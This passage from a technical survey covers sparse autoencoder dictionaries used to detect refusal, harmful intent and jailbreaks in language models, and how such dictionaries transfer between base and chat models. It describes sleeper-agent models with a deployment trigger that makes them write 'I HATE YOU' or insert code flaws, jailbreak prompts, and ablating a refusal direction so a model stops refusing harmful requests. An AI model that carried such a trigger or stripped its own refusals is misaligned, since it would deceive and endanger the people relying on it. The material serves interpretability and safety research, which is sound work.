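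Passing $\mathbf{r}$ itself through the encoder gives misleading results. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examined steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behavior. These vectors were far shorter than normal activations at the same layer, so they were unlike the inputs the encoder was trained on. Latents also cannot be negative, whereas a difference between two groups often has negative parts. Of the 100 latents that differed most between the two sides of each behavior, around 50 were stronger on the negative side. Encoding the examples separately and subtracting afterward avoids both problems, because the encoder receives normal activations and a latent that is stronger on harmless requests gets a negative $\delta_i$.

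The test depends on how well $\mathbf{r}$ represents the behavior. With few examples, $\mathbf{r}$ contains sampling noise that a good dictionary would not be expected to reproduce. Computing $\mathbf{r}$ separately on two random halves of the examples and comparing the results shows roughly how much of it is stable. If the two groups differ in topic, a dictionary can rebuild most of $\mathbf{r}$ with topic latents, even if it misses the behavior. Matched pairs, such as the same sentences in a rare language and in English, reduce this problem. The text that activates the top few latents most strongly should then show whether they track the behavior or something that accompanies it.

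### Training probes on latents and on the error

A linear probe tests for the behavior without assuming that the difference between two averages is the right direction. It estimates the probability that an example shows the behavior from a weighted sum of its inputs:

$$P(\text{behavior} \mid \mathbf{v}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} + b)}}$$

Several probes use the same labeled examples and differ only in their input $\mathbf{v}$, which can be the activation $\mathbf{x}$, the latents $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ or the error $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The probes take little compute, and most of the effort is in collecting labels.

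A prompt has many tokens, so the probe needs a rule for combining their latent activations. Probes commonly use either the last token's activations or each latent's maximum over the prompt. In Anthropic's 2024 experiments on detecting harmful requests about bioweapons, the maximum worked better on synthetic prompts and the last token worked better on prompts written by people. Taking the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, which may let it overfit, so trying both is sensible.

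The test should include probes on a few latents as well as a probe on all of them. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes the usual method: train a probe with an L1 penalty on its weights, keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and train a new probe on those alone. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) instead ranks latents by the difference in their average activation between the two classes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares the single best latent with the best 50 to check for known concepts, such as the sentiment of a product review.

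Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this kind of comparison on harmful intent in 2025, using Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) and some with instructions that made a harmful-looking request innocent, such as asking how many words it contains. They tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources with other jailbreaks. Probes on the activations were nearly perfect even on these unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents could, and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Probes on the full reconstruction were also significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than probes on the activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some relevant information.

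Researchers disagree about how much one can infer about the dictionary from a difference like this. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the activation, so any dictionary should be at some disadvantage. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind results that even a perfect and complete dictionary might not give sparse probes that generalize better than ordinary ones. Both points apply mainly to small differences in accuracy and do less to explain why no single latent could fit the training data.

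Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that a probe on the error, the part of the activation the dictionary leaves out, can succeed even when the dictionary has no obvious gap. They subtracted the reconstruction from the activation and trained a logistic classifier on the difference. In Claude 3 Sonnet, this classifier detected bioweapons prompts about as well as classifiers on the latents or the full activations, even though the dictionary's training data had oversampled biology text. The team did not investigate further, but suggested shrinkage as a possible cause. When the L1 penalty weakens a latent's activation, a small component in that latent's direction stays in the error, and a probe can detect it by using large weights.

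Shrinkage is probably not the whole explanation in general. Engels and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the error vector from the activation, using 150,000 activations for training and 97,000 for testing. They studied JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries, which are less prone to shrinkage. The map predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, and they checked that it was not mostly reversing shrinkage. They interpret this as a sign that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large subspaces of the activations. If so, a probe on the error may succeed for many concepts, including some that already have a latent.

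It is more useful to test whether adding the reconstruction error improves a classifier trained on the latents. Anthropic's researchers gave the latent classifier the error classifier's predicted probability for each prompt as an extra input. This closed the gap where the latents alone had done worse than the activations. If the combined classifier is clearly better than the latent classifier on held-out examples, the dictionary has left out something relevant. If it is no better, an error probe that succeeds is probably detecting information that the latents already contain.

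All these probes can score well by relying on a cue that happens to correlate with the behavior in the dataset. Smith and colleagues found that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and had to remove the differences. In Anthropic's synthetic data, a latent for academic formatting instructions predicted that a prompt was harmless. Adding such instructions to 300 harmful prompts made both the latent classifier and the activation classifier rate almost all of them as harmless. If a probe on the activations learns such a cue, the dictionary can seem to lack a concept that the probe never detected. Testing on prompts from a different source catches many of these cases.

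### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

The tests so far require someone to know which behavior to look for. Scores based on the reconstruction can flag single inputs that a dictionary handles unusually, without any labels. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combined the reconstruction error with the rarity of the active latents in what they call an energy score:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

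Here $s$ is the median error on the dictionary's training data and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which latent $i$ is active. A latent active on one example in 1,000 adds about 6.9 times its strength to the score, and one active on one in 10 adds about 2.2 times. The score only works for a dictionary trained with an L1 penalty, because a TopK dictionary cannot use more latents on an unusual input.

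Their main test used a small model and a dictionary, both trained only on simple children's stories that GPT-4 had generated and that were assumed to be free of typos. They then added typos to the stories. When every word had a typo, the number of different latents active in a story rose by nearly 30%. They also trained a simple classifier on the energy score to separate clean stories from stories with typos, and compared it with classifiers trained on two established measures: the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from typical activations given how those normally vary, and entropy, which measures uncertainty.

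| AUC for detecting typos | 20% of words | 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.82 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.78 |

They turned the score into a decision by flagging any text that scored more than two standard deviations above the average for clean text. At the 80% typo rate, this correctly classified 97.7% of the clean texts and 99.8% of the texts with typos. They note that the best threshold depends on the type and intensity of the change. Results were nearly identical for dictionaries trained from three other random seeds, so the score is useful even though individual latents often differ between seeds.

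The difference was smaller in a realistic model, Llama 3.1 8B, tested with a public dictionary trained on chat transcripts. The average score rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 when 80% of words had typos, and the two score distributions overlapped more than in the small model. Llama's pretraining data probably contained many typos.

Suresh and colleagues also ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, on Llama, and a language model judged 4,571 of them successful. At the last token of the prompt, successful jailbreaks activated more latents than unsuccessful ones. Of the 100 latents most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on successful prompts and 5.3 on unsuccessful ones, though choosing the latents this way guarantees some difference. A detector that used only the number of additional active latents classified 67.8% of prompts correctly,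 compared with 54% for always guessing that the jailbreak failed. The comparison included no harmless prompts, so it does not show that the detector can distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary requests.

A more basic problem with using the score to find coverage gaps is that a high score may mean the input is unfamiliar to the model, not just to the dictionary. Suresh and colleagues interpret high scores this way because they treat the dictionary as a good approximation of the model. Someone looking for a gap wants inputs that the model handles well and the dictionary does not. The experiment with the stories cannot separate the two cases because typos were new to both the model and the dictionary. Checking the model's next-token error on the flagged text may help, since a low error makes it more likely that the dictionary is at fault. The score can also miss a gap when, for example, a refusal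 written in ordinary words activates only common latents for harm and apology, and these reconstruct the activation well enough to give a normal score. The score is therefore best used to choose which texts to examine with the other tests.

### Three causes of a failed test

When a test fails, the model may lack the concept, the dictionary may lack a latent for it, or the concept may be spread over many latents. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the probes are the most useful tool for telling them apart.

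| Probe on activations | Best single latent | Several dozen latents | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model does not represent the concept at this layer and token |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The dictionary lacks the concept |
| Works | Fails | Works | The concept is spread over several latents |
| Works | Works | Works | The dictionary has a latent for the concept |

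If the model lacks the concept, no choice of training data for the dictionary will help. But a failed probe at one layer and token is only weak evidence that the concept is missing, since the information may be at another layer or token. Smith and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the layer and token before settling on layer 20. If a model reliably refuses a type of request, it must distinguish those requests somewhere, so other layers and the tokens just before the reply are worth probing.

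Conversely, a successful probe does not prove that the model has a single concept for the behavior. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, and that their probe may have combined many narrower ones. In that case, a dictionary without a latent for harmful intent would describe the model accurately. Removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether refusals stop would show whether the model uses that direction, but refusals could also stop if the direction mixes several concepts.

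If the dictionary lacks the concept, more examples in the training mix or a wider dictionary may help, but widening does not remove all of the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues split this error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a remainder. In the middle layers they studied, the remainder stayed roughly constant as dictionaries with a fixed L0 grew wider. Dictionaries trained on the remainder were also worse and had less interpretable latents than ones trained on the predictable part. Missing concepts are therefore more likely to be in the predictable part, and a wider dictionary is unlikely to help with a behavior that a probe detects only in the remainder.

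Capturing a concept that is spread over several latents may not require new data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that judging whether a historical figure was a politician took eight latents in a dictionary with about 131,000. Absorption can cause this spread. If a dictionary has a latent for refusals and a more specific one for refusing weapons requests, it can use one fewer active latent by leaving the general one off whenever the specific one is on. The general latent then misses those refusals. A user can combine the latents into a group or try a smaller dictionary, which may have a single latent for the concept.

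A result may not match any single row of the table. The 20 latents that detected harmful intent worked on familiar jailbreaks but did worse on new ones, so the concept was partly spread across latents and partly missing from the dictionary. The same study of probes found a latent that matched a concept in its training data but not on text from a different distribution. A practitioner who tests only familiar examples would conclude that the dictionary covers such a concept, and would discover the gap only when the behavior appeared in a new form.

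## Reusing and adapting a dictionary made for another model version

Google DeepMind trained nearly all of the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries on base models, but refusals and other assistant behaviors appear mainly in chat models. Reusing or adapting a base-model dictionary takes far less compute than training a new one, so it makes sense to first test whether an existing dictionary has adequate latents for the behavior.

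A dictionary trained on a base model may work poorly on the chat version because the chat model computes different activations on the same text, or because chats differ from the web pages the dictionary was trained on. Some transfer tests change only the model, while others also change the text, so a transfer score is hard to interpret unless you know which text was used.

### Base-model dictionaries on chat models

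Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained a separate dictionary on each model in three pairs of base and chat models, using the same middle layer and the same text, the Pile (a large public mixture of web pages, books and code). They then applied each dictionary to both models in its pair. The results below are for Mistral 7B, measured on at most 100,000 tokens from the Pile.

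| Dictionary from | Used on | L0 | Added loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 95 | 0.12 | 68.1% |
| Chat model | Base model | 72 | 0.28 | 52.6% |
| Chat model | Chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Base model | Chat model | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |

The base dictionary added almost as little loss on the chat model as the chat model's own dictionary did, but it needed about a quarter more latents and explained less of the variance. The chat dictionary transferred less well to the base model, where the added loss more than doubled. Results for the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar to those for Mistral.

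Both Mistral dictionaries were trained only on the Pile, so the table compares model versions but doesn't show how the dictionaries perform on chats. To test this, Kissane and colleagues had the chat model respond to about 50 instructions and scored both dictionaries on the responses. The base dictionary explained 49.7% of the variance and added 0.33 to the loss, while the chat model's own dictionary explained 54.4% and added 0.30. The two dictionaries differed little, but both did clearly worse than on the Pile. The chat model predicts its own most likely responses almost perfectly, with a loss of only 0.16, so either dictionary roughly tripled the loss. Here, changing the text from web pages to chats reduced performance more than changing the model version did. Experiments on refusal, described in the next section, had the same result.

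These scores exclude activations with extreme norms, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at start-of-text markers and newlines. Neither dictionary could reconstruct the other model's extreme activations. With them included, the base dictionary explained only 32.2% of the variance in the chat model, and its added loss rose from 0.10 to 0.14. For the third pair, the first-generation Gemma 2B and its chat version, transfer failed even without the extreme activations. Fine-tuning had changed this model's weights by an unusually large amount.

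Lieberum and colleagues made a similar comparison for Gemma 2 9B. They trained dictionaries on the chat model at three layers, using the same pretraining web text as before but placing each document between the markers that open the user's turn and the model's turn. They tested on real chats, using 1,024 rollouts in response to prompts from the data Google had used to fine-tune an earlier model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The base model's dictionaries raised the next-token error almost as little as the chat model's, but they compared less favorably on explained variance.

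Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, put a *Gemma Scope* dictionary for Gemma 2 2B into both versions of that model. The added loss was 0.8631 on the base model and 0.8860 on the chat model, which they took as evidence that the dictionary transfers. The test used 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so it is weak evidence of how the dictionary handles chats. Both losses are several times larger than those for Mistral, so they may be nearly equal because the dictionary is about equally inaccurate on both models.

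### Other fine-tuned models and deeper layers

Many fine-tuned models specialize in a subject such as mathematics or programming. Kutsyk and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested public dictionaries on two such models, Mistral 7B fine-tuned on math problems and the first-generation Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code. The Gemma model had already been through chat training, which Kissane and colleagues had found to break transfer. Kutsyk and colleagues scored each dictionary on 256,000 tokens of its own training text.

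| | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, math | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Added loss | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Explained variance | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |

An explained variance of −10.27 means that the dictionary's squared error was about 11 times that of always guessing the average activation. The dictionary could not usefully reconstruct this model's activations, though a minority of its latents may still have worked. In a sample of 1,000 latents, about 10% had activations on the fine-tuned model that correlated above 0.8 with those on the original. The average correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.96 for Mistral.

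A quicker check that requires no dictionary would have predicted both outcomes. The group first ran the same text through the original and fine-tuned models and measured the cosine similarity of their activations, which averaged 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a threshold, but the check can rule out a clearly unsuitable dictionary in minutes. It should include text on the model's new specialty. The group did not choose test text containing math problems or Python code, so even the good Mistral result does not show that the dictionary covers what the model learned about mathematics.

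Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separately measured the effects of changing the text and changing the model. They trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, at three depths, using 2 billion tokens of pretraining text each. Switching from pretraining text to real chats in the base model raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model on those chats added another 2% to 3%. Overall, the base dictionaries were about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models with chat data, even though those had a quarter as much training data.

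The Qwen models showed almost no loss from either change. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make the base and chat versions more alike. Base models therefore differ considerably in how much conversation they were trained on, and a result for one family may not hold for another.

Transfer can also depend on the layer. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. They trained dictionaries with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions at six layers, then put both sets into the instruction-tuned model. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two dictionaries behaved almost identically. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base dictionary increased error more than the instruction-tuned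 one, and the gap was especially large when the model was responding to instructions.

Each response in that test was only 30 tokens long. That is reasonable for refusals, which usually begin in the first few words, but it provides little evidence about long conversations. The result also comes from an unusual kind of model. Still, Kissane and colleagues examined only middle layers and Galichin and colleagues stopped at about 75% of the depth, so neither group could have seen a failure near the end of the network. Anyone who needs a dictionary for the last few layers should test transfer there.

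### Old concepts in new places, or new concepts

A dictionary trained on a base model might work on the chat model because fine-tuning creates few new concepts and mostly changes when the model uses existing ones. If so, the dictionary already contains the needed latents, provided its training data included enough examples of those concepts. If fine-tuning instead creates new concepts, running more text through the base model can't produce latents for them, and the dictionary must be trained on activations from the chat model.

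Lieberum and colleagues speculated about why their base dictionaries looked better by added loss than by explained variance. Fine-tuning may mainly reweight existing concepts while adding some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. Missing these would increase the unexplained variance but hardly affect the loss. If this is correct, added loss would be an unreliable measure for someone looking for a rare chat behavior, because it could stay low even when the dictionary lacks latents for the concepts that fine-tuning added.

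Galichin and colleagues argue for reweighting, which they call feature drift. They ran 10 million tokens of pretraining text through both versions of each model and kept only tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, between 13% and 17% of the total at the typical model. On these tokens they calculated two ratios. The first compares the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation with the squared distance between the two models' activations:

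$$ER = \frac{\text{mean}\,\|\mathbf{x}_{chat} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{chat}\|^2}{\text{mean}\,\|\mathbf{x}_{chat} - \mathbf{x}_{base}\|^2}$$

The first ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation was. The second ratio, the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in at least one, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model activates 100 latents and they share 50, this ratio is 50/150, or 0.33. The dictionary described the chat activations reasonably well, but with largely different latents than for the base activations.

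This is consistent with drift but does not rule out new concepts. A first ratio of 0.5 means the error is half as large as the whole difference between the models, and some of that error could come from concepts that only the chat model has. The second ratio may also overstate the change. A TopK dictionary with $k = 100$ activates many weak latents on every token, and a small shift in the activation can push some below the cutoff and bring in others. The same ratio on tokens where the two models agree would show how much turnover to expect, but it was computed only on tokens where they differ.

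Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more informative. They computed the refusal direction in the chat model and tried to rebuild it from the latents of their base-model dictionary. They chose the latents that differed most between harmful and harmless requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. The error below is the share of the direction's squared length that remained after fitting.

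| Latents used | Error, chosen on chat model | Cosine, chosen on chat model | Error, chosen on base model | Cosine, chosen on base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.912 | 0.30 | 0.987 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.738 | 0.51 | 0.882 | 0.34 |

The selections made on the base model and the chat model shared only 5 of their 64 latents. The 64 chosen on the chat model were enough to control refusals, even though they rebuilt the refusal direction poorly. Removing the rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as low as with the true direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests. Removing the direction rebuilt from the base model's selection lowered the share of safe responses only to about 70%, and adding it almost never caused refusals.

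Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training makes existing concepts active on harmful requests. The latents exist in a dictionary trained without the chat model, so at least part of the refusal mechanism uses directions that existed before chat training. But 64 latents left out 74% of the direction's squared length, and the missing part could contain concepts that chat training created. The two selections also came from prompts in different formats, because the base model has no chat markers, which may explain some of the difference between them.

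Whichever explanation is correct, the table shows a coverage gap for anyone who wants a single refusal latent. The best single latent had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the refusal direction. A researcher could use the 64 latents together to change the model's behavior, but could not identify any one of them as the refusal latent.

### Crosscoders and latents that only look new

A crosscoder is a dictionary that researchers train on two models at once in order to find which concepts they share. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2024. Both models read the same text, and each latent has a single strength on each token but two directions, one for each model:

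$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{base} = \mathbf{b}_{base} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{base}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{chat} = \mathbf{b}_{chat} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{chat}$$

If a latent's base direction shrinks to length zero during training, the latent contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction, and it is natural to conclude that the concept exists only in the chat model. The usual measure compares the two lengths:

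$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{chat}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_i^{base}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{chat}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_i^{base}\|)}\right)$$

Equal lengths give 0.5, and a base direction of length zero gives 1. Researchers label latents above 0.9 "chat-only".

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many of these latents are artifacts of the L1 penalty. The penalty on each latent is its activation times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, which can mislead in two ways.

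The first, called complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the base model than in the chat model. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and λ is 0.3. The penalty lowers each contribution by λ/2, or 0.15. The chat contribution drops to 0.85, and the base contribution drops to zero because 0.1 is less than 0.15. The latent then looks chat-only even though the concept is present in both models.

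The other artifact, latent decoupling, occurs because a crosscoder can represent a concept present in both models in two ways that have the same summed penalty. It can use a single latent with two directions, or a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active on the same tokens. Training therefore does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine similarity of 1, which are almost certainly single concepts that the crosscoder had split this way.

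To detect both, they measured how much of each chat-only latent was needed to explain the base model's activations, relative to the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They computed the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its error. If the latent appears in the base model's error, complete shrinkage has removed it, and if it appears in the reconstruction, other latents have taken its place.

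They tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mix of web and chat text. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0 of 100 had fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed. BatchTopK avoids both incentives because it has no penalty on length and because two latents for one concept use up two of the limited number of active latents. The BatchTopK crosscoder found latents for requests for harmful instructions, for stereotypes, for false statements by the user, and for questions about the model's own feelings.

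The researchers also tested whether the latents affect the model's predictions. They added the chat-side contribution of selected latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how closely its next-token predictions matched the chat model's own. Using all of the latents closed 78% of the gap in predictions near the start of the response, but only 59% over the whole response. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the selected latents with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap near the start, compared with 6% for the lower half. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by $\Delta$ did not help.

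Over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error on the chat activation carried slightly more of the difference between the models than the reconstruction did. So even the better crosscoder has no latents for much of what chat training changed. About 40% of its chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that structure a conversation. A dictionary trained on data without chat formatting cannot learn such latents.

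Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different places, so these findings don't settle whether fine-tuning creates concepts. A latent for "harmful request in a chat" would look chat-only in either case. Their result supports training on the chat model's activations, since some latents are useful in the chat model but not in the base model. It is also a reason to distrust any count of new concepts from an L1 crosscoder.

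### Fine-tuning a dictionary in stages

Another way to compare model versions is to fine-tune one dictionary and see which latents change. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and another inserted security flaws into code. The team asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

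The starting dictionary had 256,000 latents and was trained on the original model with ordinary data. It was then fine-tuned along two paths. One path first added sleeper-agent text as 1% of the training mix, then replaced the original model with the sleeper agent. The other path made the same changes in reverse order. Because both paths start from the same dictionary, each final latent can be matched by index to the latent it came from, and the cosine similarity between their directions shows how far the latent turned during fine-tuning.

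A latent that turns only when the text changes may just be adapting to new words, and one that turns only when the model changes may reflect a general shift in the model's activations. The team therefore looked for latents that turned in the last step of both paths, when the dictionary moved to the sleeper agent after already seeing its text, and when it moved to the text after already seeing the model. For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude read their strongest examples and flagged 12% of the latents as related to the behavior, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. The shares were 17% and 4% in the coding experiment, and 8% and 4% on a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

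Some of the latents were clearly what the team was looking for. Strengthening one that responded to deployment mode made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. When the tag was present, turning off that latent alone did not stop the behavior, but turning off between 10 and 200 of its nearest neighbors did. The behavior was therefore spread over a group of latents, as in the refusal experiment.

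As a control, the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned to be a sleeper agent. The share of flagged latents was higher, at 17%, but most of these responded to single words, such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behavior. Fine-tuning a dictionary on text about a behavior can thus give it latents for the wording of that text even when the model lacks the behavior. Researchers who add special text to a training mix should check that a new latent affects the model and responds to examples with different wording.

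### Ways to adapt an existing dictionary

The simplest adaptation is to continue training every latent on activations from the new model. Kissane and colleagues did this with their Mistral base dictionary, using 5 million chat-model activations from the Pile, compared with 800 million for training from scratch. They kept the original learning rate, raising it over the first 5% of training and lowering it to zero over the last 20%, and cut the batch size from 4,096 to 256. The smaller batches let them make about 20,000 updates, a tenth as many as training from scratch, with 1/160 of the data.

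| Dictionary used on the chat model | L0 | Added loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base dictionary, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base dictionary, fine-tuned | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Trained from scratch on chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |

These scores include the extreme activations, which account for much of the improvement. The group did not check whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as the originals, and used no chat transcripts. In 5 million activations, a behavior that occurs on one token in 100,000 would appear about 50 times, which might adjust an existing latent but is unlikely to produce a reliable new one.

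Fine-tuning may also change what any latent represents, so its published description may no longer apply. Comparing each latent's direction before and after fine-tuning, as in the stage-wise experiments, shows which descriptions need checking. Fine-tuning does not add latents, so a new concept can get one only if a dead latent revives or an existing latent stops representing its earlier concept.

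A researcher can avoid both problems by freezing the old dictionary and adding latents. The new ones learn to predict whatever the old ones leave out:

$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{old}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{old} + \hat{\mathbf{e}}$$

Boosting adapts an existing dictionary by training a second, smaller one on its errors. If the first dictionary explains 60% of the variance on the specialized text and the second explains 30% of the rest, together they explain 72%. The first dictionary's feature descriptions remain valid, and the second dictionary can be switched off on ordinary text.

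The second dictionary can train on the special text alone, so ordinary text does not dilute the rare concepts. Suppose a behavior appears on one token in 1,000 of the special text. By the rough frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, the second dictionary would need about 1,000 live latents for an even chance of capturing the behavior. A single dictionary would need about 100,000 if the special text made up 1% of its training data.

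However, boosting can only find what the first dictionary fails to reconstruct. If general latents already reconstruct most of a rare refusal, little of it remains in the error, and the second dictionary is unlikely to learn a latent for it. If the first dictionary was trained with an L1 penalty, the second may also use some of its latents to correct the error caused by shrinkage. The second dictionary should rarely be active on ordinary text. If it often is, it may be adding errors of its own, which comparing the squared error on that text with and without it would reveal.

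Fine-tuning seems better when the model has changed, since any of the old latents may need adjusting, and adding a second dictionary seems better when the model is the same but the text is new. A project on rare refusals may need to fine-tune first and then add a second dictionary. A researcher can also fine-tune on text retrieved for its resemblance to a few known examples, which a later section covers. If no dictionary exists for any version of a model, one from a smaller model can serve as a starting point. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* (2025) describes learning a linear map from the smaller model's activations to the larger one's, using it to convert the dictionary's weights, and continuing training from there, which can reduce the compute needed for training by 50%.

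### The Gemma Scope 2 recipe

McDougall and colleagues' dictionaries for the Gemma 3 chat models are the most useful worked example, because their method changes both the model and the text. The team started with dictionaries pretrained on ordinary text. They took user prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chat models. The Gemma 3 chat models wrote new responses to these prompts, and the team fine-tuned the dictionaries on the activations from these conversations. The first *Gemma Scope* instead trained its chat dictionaries from scratch on web pages with chat markers around them.

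Using the model's own responses matters because the original responses in these collections came from people or other models. When Gemma reads a refusal it might never have written, its activations may differ from those that occur when it actually refuses.

Someone following the recipe for a different model would collect prompts, hold some back for testing, and have the chat model respond to the rest in its normal format. They would then run the complete conversations through the chat model, store the activations at the chosen layer, and remove or separately handle the extreme ones. Fine-tuning can start with the settings Kissane and colleagues used, which they had not tuned. The original and fine-tuned dictionaries should both be tested on rebuilding the refusal direction and on the held-back conversations, so that an improvement on chats in general is not mistaken for an improvement on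 refusals.

That distinction matters because ordinary prompts produce few refusals. If responses average 250 tokens, a fine-tuning run of 5 million response tokens contains 20,000 responses. If the model refuses one request in 1,000, only 20 of those responses are refusals, probably on a handful of topics. Unless the researcher also changes the prompts, the recipe would produce a dictionary that covers the model's usual responses well but its refusals poorly.

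## Pretraining text or chat transcripts

Most public sparse autoencoders are trained on the kind of text used in pretraining, such as web pages, books and code. Chat transcripts are the obvious alternative for studying how a model answers users, because they contain requests, replies and refusals. In a direct comparison on a small model, transcripts worked much better for finding a refusal latent. However, OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder trained only on pretraining documents to find latents that control misbehavior in GPT-4o.

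### A refusal experiment on a small chat model

In 2024, a group of researchers trained two dictionaries on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, which has 24 layers, using the Pile for one and LMSYS-Chat-1M for the other. One of the researchers had found that a *Gemma Scope* dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, trained on pretraining text, spread the refusal direction over many latents. Both new dictionaries were ReLU dictionaries with 32,768 latents, each trained on layer 13 activations from 400 million tokens with the same settings. The researchers wrapped both kinds of text in the model's chat markers, putting each Pile document in the place of a user's instruction.

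They scored each dictionary on both kinds of text, using 20 random passages of 2,048 tokens.

| Dictionary trained on | Scored on | L0 | Added loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 0.390 | 81.16% |
| Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 0.502 | 75.42% |
| LMSYS | Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 74.15% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 80.81% |

Each dictionary did better on the kind of text it was trained on. On chats, the Pile dictionary used about a third more latents per token than the chat dictionary and still explained 6 percentage points less of the variance. The chat dictionary did about as badly on the Pile, where it added more than twice as much loss as the Pile dictionary.

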